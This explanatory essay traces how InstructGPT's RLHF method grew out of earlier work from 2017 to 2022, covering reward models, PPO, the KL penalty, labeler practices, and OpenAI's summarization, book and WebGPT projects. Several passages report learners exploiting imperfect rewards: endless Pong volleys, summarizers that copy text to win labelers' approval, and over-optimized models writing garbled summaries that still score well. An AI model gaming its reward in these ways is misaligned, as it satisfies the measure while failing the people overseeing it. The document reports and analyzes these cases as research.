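# How much of InstructGPT's training method was already public: earlier and parallel work on human feedback, 2017–2022

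## The question and the three training steps

InstructGPT is a family of language models that follow written instructions. The AI company OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but did not reliably do what users asked, and trained it further on examples and judgements from people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models to the public on 27 January 2022, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the technical details. OpenAI later drew on the same procedure for ChatGPT.

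Much of that procedure had been published before 2022, some of it in OpenAI's own papers, and other companies were working on similar methods. So it is an open question how much the InstructGPT paper added to what was already known or would have been discovered within months. The answer depends on what the method is, when OpenAI made it public, and what should count as new.

### What a pretrained model does with a request

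A pretrained language model has learned only to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. To produce a paragraph, it generates a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. GPT-3 learned this from a large quantity of web pages and books, and nothing in that training marked a request as something to fulfil.

In *Lecture 1* of a course on training with human feedback, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of typing "The president of the United States in 2006 was" into a pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model supplies the right name, George W. Bush, but then continues to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, so its output doesn't read as an answer. Tülu 3, which was trained further to answer people, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

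GPT-3 could also respond to an instruction by writing more instructions instead of following it. In a sample that OpenAI published with the announcement, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. The OpenAI researcher Jan Leike described the same behaviour to Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*.

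Ouyang and colleagues use "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example of an instruction, and they print GPT-3's output for a similar one. That prompt was a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three other story assignments, none of them about a frog. This was a sensible prediction, because on the web a line like that plausibly sits in a list of writing exercises and is followed by another exercise. But Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

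GPT-3 could still write frog stories. Its users learned to phrase a request as the start of a document, since an opening line like "There once was a wise frog named Julius" leads into a story more naturally than a bare command does. They also learned to put two finished frog stories in the prompt and let the model produce a third. Sometimes even a plain question worked. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a particular list was for in a piece of code, its output answered the question about half the time.

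OpenAI said the new training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. So rivals could learn from InstructGPT mostly how to get a model to do on request what it could already do.

### One request through the three steps

The first step is to collect *demonstrations*, which are responses that people write as examples for the model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it calls labelers. A labeler who receives the request "Write a story about a wise frog", for example, writes the story. If a request is vague, the labeler tries to work out what the user wanted, and skips it if the task is too unclear.

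OpenAI then trains GPT-3 on many requests paired with their demonstrations, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but in these texts a story always follows a request for a story. The model picks up this pattern and also applies it to requests for which nobody wrote a demonstration.

In step one, people have to write every example, and the model is trained only on what they wrote, never on its own writing. If the model's frog stories tend to be dull, nothing in this step corrects that. Lambert argues for bringing in human judgement because people can easily tell which of two poems is better but can rarely write a masterpiece.

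**The second step** collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several frog stories, which differ because it draws its tokens partly at random. In one story the frog might settle a quarrel between two herons, in another it might do nothing wise, and a third might break off halfway. A labeler ranks the stories from best to worst. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking breaks down into *comparisons*, which are a person's judgements of which of two responses is better. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

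OpenAI uses the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes in a request and a response and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts the model so that the response the labeler preferred in each pair tends to get the higher score. A wide gap between two scores corresponds to near certainty that a person would prefer the higher-scoring story, and a narrow gap to nearly even odds. Once trained, the reward model can score a frog story that no one has read, more quickly and cheaply than a person could.

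The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was no single set of preferences for the reward model to learn. OpenAI also told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data. A high score therefore means roughly that these contractors, given these instructions, would probably have liked the response.

The third step is **reinforcement learning**, which is training by trial and error. The model receives the frog request and writes a whole story, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model so that high-scoring stories become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over tens of thousands of different requests. The only new data it needs is the requests, because nobody has to write or rank anything.

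If the reward model slightly overrates long stories, trial and error will lead the model to write longer stories that score higher but that readers like less. OpenAI therefore lowers the score as the model drifts away from the version produced in step one. This deduction is called the KL penalty. OpenAI can also repeat the process by having labelers rank stories from the improved model and training a new reward model on those rankings, though most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT project came from models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

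Steps two and three together are *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People often use the name loosely for all three.

In the InstructGPT paper's method, the reward model is used only during training. The trained model then writes a single response, and the labelers' preferences have already shaped how it writes. Kahn, writing on the day of the announcement, instead described InstructGPT as guessing which of its own responses a person would prefer and outputting that one. That describes best-of-n sampling, in which the model drafts several responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling is a real alternative, and a simpler one, since it needs a reward model but no reinforcement learning.

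When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote one in French about a lost and exhausted frog determined to reach ancient Greece. Given the same request in Swedish, it wrote the story mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select among the outputs.

### Three dates

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 and made it the default on its API, the paid service through which outside developers use its models. The InstructGPT models had already been in beta there for more than a year. OpenAI dates an earlier version to January 2021. According to Ouyang and colleagues, that first beta model was trained with only one of the three steps, supervised fine-tuning.

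OpenAI posted *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as a preprint on 4 March 2022, five weeks after the announcement. The announcement had already described the three steps, so January is the safer date for when outsiders could have known the outline. However, according to a footnote in the announcement, the models customers were using came from a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe later.

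### What should count as new

The InstructGPT paper discloses a great deal, from the layout of the labeling screen to the settings of the learning algorithm, but much of this restates earlier work. The authors write that their method follows two earlier OpenAI projects, and they describe their work as a "direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks. A reader who already knew those earlier papers therefore learned less from this one than its length suggests.

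*Counterfactual disclosure* is the smaller quantity because it includes only what a publication revealed beyond what others already knew or would soon have published anyway. It depends partly on timing. If another lab would have published the same finding four months later, the first paper made the finding public four months sooner.

The nearest published idea is "counterfactual possession", from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it. The term refers to cases where someone would have acquired the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it independently, getting it from others who have it, or learning it from a different group's publication. The more likely any of these is, the less the publication changes.

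They also argue that a publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. So the answer can vary with the reader. The same paper might be of little use to a lab with its own labelers and a half-built reward model, but very useful to a start-up.

The imagined history leaves out only the InstructGPT announcement and paper, and keeps the earlier papers, including OpenAI's own. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole strand of research rather than a single paper, because a harmless-looking result may become important once others improve it. That is good advice for someone deciding what to publish, but it would change the question here. OpenAI also wrote several of the earlier papers, so leaving out the whole strand would remove most of the method.

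Three tests bear on the size of what is left.

- Was each component public earlier? This is mostly a matter of reading older papers and checking dates. A component passes if the older description was full enough for a competent team to rebuild it, and a passing mention would not do.
- Would someone else have published it soon? The evidence here is work that other groups had under way before they could read about InstructGPT. A paper from the summer of 2022 proves little unless the project behind it began earlier. Independence is also hard to establish in a field where people change employers. By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared, two of its authors had left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for the rival lab Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center.
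- Did others in fact rely on this paper? Lambert credits InstructGPT with making the three-stage recipe "canonical". But a team may cite the best-known description of a method that it could have taken from an older one, and a citation alone does not tell the two cases apart.

The tests can disagree. Every component might have been in print by 2020 while nearly everyone learned the method from the 2022 paper.

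Shevlane and Dafoe object to the second test. They think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow, and should disregard the argument that somebody else will publish anyway. If every group used that excuse, every group would publish. That seems right as advice, and it would apply to OpenAI's decision in 2022. But any estimate of how much difference the decision made has to consider what other groups would have done.

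Checking which components were already public does not show whether anyone knew how they would work together on a wide mix of tasks. A team in 2021 could have read papers on supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning on language models. But the earlier OpenAI language work that Ouyang and colleagues say they followed was limited to narrow tasks, either continuing a text in a given style or summarizing. The team could not have looked up whether one reward model could handle frog stories, tax questions and computer code all at once, whether training on such a mixture would damage abilities the model already had, or whether paying customers would notice the difference. To find out, it would have had to hire labelers and pay for computing, and the project might have failed.

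A published demonstration removes much of that risk, even for a reader who skips the technical details, because it shows that the method works on real customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues list this among their contributions, writing that they had "validated" techniques that earlier research had tried mainly in theory, in small artificial settings or on public datasets. The beta could not have shown that the method worked, because customers could see that the model followed instructions but not which kind of training was responsible.

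How much such a demonstration taught specialists depends on what they expected beforehand. It taught them little if most already assumed in 2021 that a method that worked for summaries would work for requests in general, but a good deal if serious teams doubted this or favored another approach. The older papers show what those teams could have read. Their expectations are harder to establish, and the best evidence is what they chose to build before January 2022.

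## Training language models on human preferences, 2017–2020

Researchers used reward models in robotics and video games before applying them to language models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one as a formula. For example, a good backflip is hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds, but almost anyone can recognize one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used people's judgments to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of a robot moving, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned from these choices to predict which clip the person would prefer. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to do whatever the network scored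 highly, and the person compared new clips as the robot improved. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

The team also tried the method on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the learner. On eight robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary training with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some of them, but in Q*bert the learner never got past the first level. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that a single Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage.

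Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and they write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They describe their own contribution as scaling that approach up to large neural networks and much more complex behavior.

Two of the 2017 findings mattered later for language. People were more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring one. The reward model became unreliable if it learned only from clips made at the start of training. In Pong, such a model sometimes rewarded the learner for not losing points but not for scoring them, so the learner kept up endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

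In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations. Their learner first trained on human play and then improved through comparisons, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). InstructGPT follows the same order, so that part of its training method was public by 2018, though only for games.

### From games to text

Much of the early reinforcement learning on text used automatic scores as rewards. A common one for summaries is ROUGE, which counts how many word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. A few groups had started to use human judgements instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, who used human judgements for translation in 2018, and Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 trained dialogue systems on preferences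 that people expressed only implicitly. The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, also came from Jaques and colleagues.

The outside group whose method came closest to OpenAI's worked at universities in Darmstadt and near Tel Aviv. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used another group's ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles rather than collecting their own training data. They first checked how well ROUGE scores matched these ratings and found that the match was poor. About 60% of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE were not good by the raters' standard.

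Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings in two ways. One version learned to reproduce the rating of each summary, and the other learned to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher. The pairwise version generally did better. The best pairwise model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings, compared with 0.3 or less for ROUGE. When they used this reward to train an existing summarizer, readers rated its summaries higher on 75% of the test articles, and rated those from the same summarizer trained on ROUGE higher on 15%. The test was small, with 20 articles and three readers.

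Böhm and colleagues released their code and suggested dialogue as a next step. Their work is good evidence that someone other than OpenAI would have published a reward model for text, since a university group did so in the same month as OpenAI, using data others had collected. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the method, because their systems used reinforcement learning only to train the component that selects sentences from the article. A separate component, not trained this way, did any rephrasing. Nobody had yet used reinforcement learning with a reward learned from human judgments to change how a large pretrained language model writes.

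### GPT-2 learns to copy

Ziegler and colleagues, all at OpenAI, trained a language model on human preferences in September 2019. They used a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with 774 million parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

For each prompt, the model wrote four continuations, and a labeler hired through Scale AI picked the best one. Choosing among four made better use of the time the labeler spent reading the prompt. The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a score, so it did not have to learn English from the labels. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO then trained another copy of the language model to write continuations with high scores.

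In the first two tasks, which were about style, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens, either in a positive mood or with vivid physical description. Training took only 5,000 human choices per task, and models trained on 20,000 did no better. Labelers preferred the trained model to the untuned GPT-2 86% of the time for description and 88% of the time for positive mood. On the positive-mood task, they also preferred the trained model 77% of the time to one trained on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier. These numbers need some caution because the labelers who judged the results came from the same pool as those whose choices trained the model.

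The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and posts on the discussion site Reddit, and here the main models used 60,000 labels. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying, and when they examined the summaries they found that the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. They called the models "smart copiers" because the models skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello". Labelers slightly preferred an even simpler method, which copies the first three sentences of the text.

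The labeling was at fault because the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers themselves checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model. They found that 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries.

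Labelers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people, which the researchers thought were accurate and better, so accuracy doesn't explain this preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work fast, and that the fastest way was to pick whichever summary copied. The researchers collected labels while the model was training, with about half an hour between a summary and its label, and often discovered a drop in label quality only after the run had finished. On the four-way choices, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed around 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

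Ziegler and colleagues also tried the sequence that InstructGPT would later use, supervised fine-tuning on human summaries followed by reinforcement learning. The resulting model copied far less and had the best ROUGE scores of the models they trained, but labelers preferred the pure copier 80% of the time for Reddit and 74% for news. The full sequence was therefore public in 2019, but it appeared with a human evaluation that counted against it, and readers had to work out that the labels were the problem.

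OpenAI released some of the labels and the code for training the reward model and fine-tuning a language model against it. OpenAI had tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, according to the accompanying page, *lm-human-preferences*. The release left out the system for gathering labels during training, which OpenAI had needed for the summaries.

### The method in two formulas

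A year later, much of the same team tried summarization again. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes the method in four steps, which are InstructGPT's three with the second split in two.

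The reward model learns by minimizing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labelers' choices:

loss(r) = −E( log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) )

- x is the post.
- y⁺ is the summary that the labeler preferred, and y⁻ is the other one.
- r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to summary y of post x.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which turns any number d into a probability between 0 and 1.
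- log is the natural logarithm.
- E means the average over all comparisons in the dataset.

Suppose the reward model scores one summary at 2.5 and another at 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first summary. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. If the labeler does prefer the first summary, the comparison adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the sum that the formula averages. If the labeler prefers the second, it adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower this average.

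The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A single score therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

All of this predates 2020. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952, and chess ratings work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Christiano and colleagues had applied the model to video clips by adding up the predicted reward over each clip. Böhm and colleagues used the same formula for pairs of summaries. Ziegler and colleagues used a version for four options, which becomes the formula above when there are only two.

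The second formula gives the reward that the language model tries to raise:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes summary y when it receives post x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model from the first step writes it. If both models are equally likely to write the summary, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. The logarithm grows as the summary becomes more likely under the model in training than under the supervised model. Its average over the summaries that the model in training produces is the KL divergence, which measures how far that model has drifted from the supervised one. The coefficient β sets how heavily this drift is penalized.

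In the final run with the 6.7-billion-parameter model, β was 0.05 and the drift reached 14, so the penalty was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 on average. If training had raised the average score by 1, the penalty would have cancelled 0.7 of that gain and left 0.3. At a drift of 20, it would have cancelled the whole gain. A drift of 14 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2 million between the probabilities that the trained and supervised models give a summary. Because the ratios for each token multiply, a 40-token summary reaches that figure if the trained model is about 1.4 times as likely as the supervised model to choose each token.

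The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also discourages the model from settling on a single way of writing.

PPO adjusts the model to raise R. This is difficult because the model generates a summary one token at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished summary. PPO therefore uses an extra network, the *value function*, which predicts the final reward from a partial summary. Token choices that turn out better than this prediction become more likely. PPO also limits how much the model can change in one update, while the KL penalty applies to the total drift.

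Ziegler and colleagues replaced the two algorithms Christiano and colleagues had used with PPO, for which OpenAI had published a paper and code in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function because sharing one with the language model led to lower rewards. InstructGPT kept both formulas but changed them to handle longer rankings and address side effects on other abilities.

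### Better labels, better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues thought the copying problem came from bad labels, so they changed how they worked with labelers. They sent out large batches instead of collecting labels during training, then retrained the models on all the labels gathered so far. They hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour so that nobody earned more by rushing. During paid training, new labelers sometimes saw right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After that, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. They also fired the weakest labelers.

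Before comparing two summaries, labelers also had to write down what they understood from each one without having seen the post. This revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of the comparisons that both had judged, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The researchers estimated that their agreement with labelers averaged about 73% across all the training data. Two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree 50% of the time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the roughly 40% agreement from the four-way choices of 2019. They still show that labelers now applied much the same standard as the researchers, which they had not done in 2019.

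The main result was a comparison across model sizes. Labelers preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and around 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback.

Part of this was due to length. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the labeler's choice from which system wrote each summary and how the lengths compare, then used it to estimate what labelers would choose at equal length. The larger model's result fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

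The reward model also favored longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher slightly less than two thirds of the time.

A more serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a fair supervised baseline. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, some of them poor, while OpenAI spent thousands of hours of labeler time on comparisons. A fair baseline would have been trained on demonstrations that careful labelers had written in the same number of hours, but Stiennon and colleagues write that they couldn't afford to make one. The paper therefore shows that comparisons and reinforcement learning beat imitating uneven examples from the web. In late 2020, a team that believed in supervised training on better examples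 could reasonably stay unconvinced.

Reinforcement learning was also less essential than it looks. The team tried best-of-n sampling, which generates many summaries with the supervised model and selects the one the reward model scores highest. At the same average score, labelers found the results about as good as PPO's, though the paper doesn't give the figures. PPO needs more computation up front, but it then generates only one summary each time, while best-of-n has to generate many.

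Stiennon and colleagues also showed why the penalty matters by training a series of language models against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, people tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. One model reached a drift of 250, compared with 14 in the final run. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and many of its other summaries ended with some form of "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, which may be why the reward model scored them highly.

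The most useful test of whether the method would work beyond summaries of Reddit posts was on news articles. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and the models had seen no human feedback on news. Even so, the larger model's news summaries were almost as good as those of a same-sized model trained on news. The reward model agreed with labelers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another. This suggested that a reward model could learn something general about quality, though summarizing news and summarizing Reddit posts are still versions of the same task.

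OpenAI released the 64,832 comparisons used to train the final reward models, along with its evaluation data. The code it released was more limited than in 2019. The code page, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, has code for running the finished supervised model, reward model and model trained with reinforcement learning. According to the paper, these are the 1.3-billion-parameter versions.

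### What an outside team could have built by the end of 2020

A competent team could have built a good summarizer. It had the formulas, learning rates, batch sizes, excerpts from the labelers' instructions and screenshots of the labeling website, and it could train a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons without hiring labelers. A company or well-funded university group could afford the computing. Stiennon and colleagues report using about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning on their larger model (a GPU is the type of chip used to train neural networks), which would cost around $23,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The same team could probably have handled another narrow task, such as replying to customer complaints, if it had examples to imitate and people to compare the results.

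Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their method "could be applied to any task where humans can compare samples", and named dialogue and question answering as examples. They also suggested training on feedback from many tasks at once, to get more out of each label. The idea behind InstructGPT was therefore in print by 2020, but only as a suggestion without results.

To act on that suggestion, the team would first have needed working software. OpenAI's 2019 code could train models but had been tested only at 124 million parameters, and its 2020 code could only run models, not train them. Mistakes in this kind of training are easy to make and hard to see. During the 2019 project, a change to OpenAI's code flipped the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only such text, whatever the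 prompt. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), in which an outside group rebuilt the 2020 summarizer from scratch, lists more than 20 details that mattered. A good team could have found them in 2021, but it would have taken time.

Getting a pretrained model was a smaller obstacle. OpenAI had not released GPT-3, but GPT-2 and Google's T5 (up to 11 billion parameters) were freely available. A model with 1.3 billion parameters had been enough for the summarization work, so a team without GPT-3 could still have tried the method.

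Getting the data was a bigger problem. Reddit had supplied both the posts and more than 100,000 human summaries, so OpenAI had never had to pay for demonstrations. No comparable collection existed for everything people might ask of a language model. Building one would have required finding out what users wanted and paying people to write good answers.

The labelers would have needed instructions, and the published ones covered only summaries. The standard for a summary is fairly clear because a labeler can check it against the post. The standard is much less clear when a labeler must choose between an entertaining frog story and a dull one that follows the request more closely, or when a user asks for something harmful. Stiennon and colleagues called the standard for a good summary "fairly straightforward" and had warned that tasks on which people disagree would take far more care.

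An outside team could have hired labelers and worked out a standard with them through discussion, as OpenAI had done for summaries, but it could not easily have obtained real user requests. OpenAI had opened its API in June 2020, and by the end of that year its customers were sending such requests to GPT-3 every day.

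## OpenAI's work of 2021: book summaries, web answers and an instruction-following beta

In 2021 OpenAI extended its work on human feedback to full-size GPT-3. It published two papers, one on summarizing books and one on answering questions with a web browser. Its customers could also try instruction-following models that year. Outsiders could see all of this before January 2022, but OpenAI had described its training methods only for the models in the two papers.

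### Summarizing a book without reading it

A labeler can read a Reddit post before comparing two summaries of it, but doing the same for a novel takes much longer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. In the time they spent producing roughly 100,000 labels, the labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

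OpenAI split the task of summarizing a book into smaller ones. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each passage in up to 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarizes the result, and the process repeats until a single summary is left. The books averaged over 100,000 words. Each gave about 200 passages, which became about 20 summaries at the next level, then a handful, then one. With each text, the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level as context for the story so far.

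Every step involves summarizing a short text, so one model can do them all. A labeler judges each summary only against the text it summarizes, so they don't need to know the book. Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in this method as a way for people to supervise models on tasks too long or specialized to check directly, a problem known as scalable oversight.

The training closely followed OpenAI's 2020 summarization work but used GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It started with supervised fine-tuning on summaries that labelers wrote, followed by many rounds of comparisons and reinforcement learning. The team began with the opening passages of each book and moved up a level only when the summaries at the current level looked reasonable, because training a model to summarize bad summaries isn't useful.

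Two changes to the labeling addressed known problems. Labelers had to judge how well each summary used its length, so that longer summaries would not win by default. Length then had little effect on the ratings. Labelers also usually compared three summaries of the same passage, so one reading of the passage gave up to three comparisons. InstructGPT's longer rankings save reading time in the same way.

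For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which could have been in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best large model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5, ratings that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries scored far below the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and mistakes in the summaries of short passages carried into the longer summaries built from them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, described this as a marriage proposal.

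Reinforcement learning clearly helped the 175-billion-parameter models and helped the 6-billion-parameter models less. But training on each book's whole tree of summaries worked only about as well as training on the first part of it, and the last large model the team trained was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug.

### A fairer test of comparisons

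The 2020 paper lacked a fair supervised baseline. In the book project, the same trained labelers produced both demonstrations and comparisons, so Wu and colleagues could compare the two as training data. They did this only with the 6-billion-parameter model and only on the lowest level of the task, summarizing passages of the original text.

With about 10,000 labels, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With about 20,000 labels, an even mix was significantly better than demonstrations alone. Including reading time, a comparison took about 1.8 minutes and a demonstration about 6.5, so 20,000 demonstrations take roughly 2,170 hours and the even mix about 1,380.

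This experiment is the best evidence from before 2022 that comparisons are worth collecting. It also suggests that a team with a few thousand labels loses little by using them all for demonstrations, because the gain from comparisons appears once the model already imitates well and further demonstrations add less and less. However, the experiment covers only one task and one model size, and it tests the reward model and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

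### WebGPT, step by step

OpenAI's second paper of the year dealt with questions that have no single right answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to search the web and write a paragraph-length answer with sources. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as why people decided that certain words are "bad".

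The model uses a text-only browser. At each step it receives the question, the current section of the page, and a short record of its previous actions. It then issues a command, such as searching Microsoft's Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage as a reference. When it issues the stop command or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the quotes and writes the answer. For the question about bad words, its sources included Vermont Public Radio and a University of Virginia news site.

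Training began with demonstrations, which were essential here because a pretrained model has never seen these commands. OpenAI recorded people answering questions in a more convenient version of the same browser. It then used about 6,000 of these sessions to fine-tune models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters through supervised learning.

Labelers then compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its references. The references made the job manageable, because checking whether a quoted source supports a claim is fairly quick, while checking the claim from scratch could take hours. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the reward model on 16,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The reward model used the same formula as in 2020, with ties counted as a 50% chance of each answer being preferred.

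Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for PPO with a KL penalty and for best-of-n sampling from the supervised model, with 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question.

WebGPT's best system was the 175-billion-parameter model with best-of-64. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them, so this suggests that the comparisons helped, although Nakano and colleagues note that a model might also win by being more consistent than the people it copies. Against the highest-voted Reddit answers, it won 69% of the time. For that test, they removed the citations and hired new labelers with minimal instructions. This result is weaker evidence, since many Reddit answers involve little effort and the difference in style could still show labelers which answer was the model's.

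The system was weaker outside its usual questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The paper highlights one failure, in which the system answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The training rewarded references that labelers found convincing, which could include unreliable sources.

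### Best-of-n beats reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling clearly outperformed reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to the plain supervised model's 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time. On the reward model's scale, these rates correspond to gaps of about 0.75 for best-of-64 and 0.32 for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main systems.

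Even the 58% depended on how good the supervised model was. Reinforcement learning had looked considerably better at first, but it lost much of its lead when the team tuned how long the supervised model trained and how randomly it sampled words.

Best-of-n succeeded partly because the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the result of the most successful search can be kept. This advantage doesn't apply to tasks like writing a story. Other reasons apply more widely. Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has almost none. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by supervised and best-of-n systems, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

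Best-of-n can stray only so far from the supervised model. Picking among 64 attempts can make a given answer at most 64 times as likely as before, because each attempt has only the original chance of producing it. This limits the drift to about 4.2, the natural logarithm of 64, whereas PPO reached an average of 14 on the same scale in the 2020 summarizer. Best-of-n can therefore find the better answers that the supervised model occasionally gives, but it can't push the model into strange text that it would almost never write, where reward models tend to fail.

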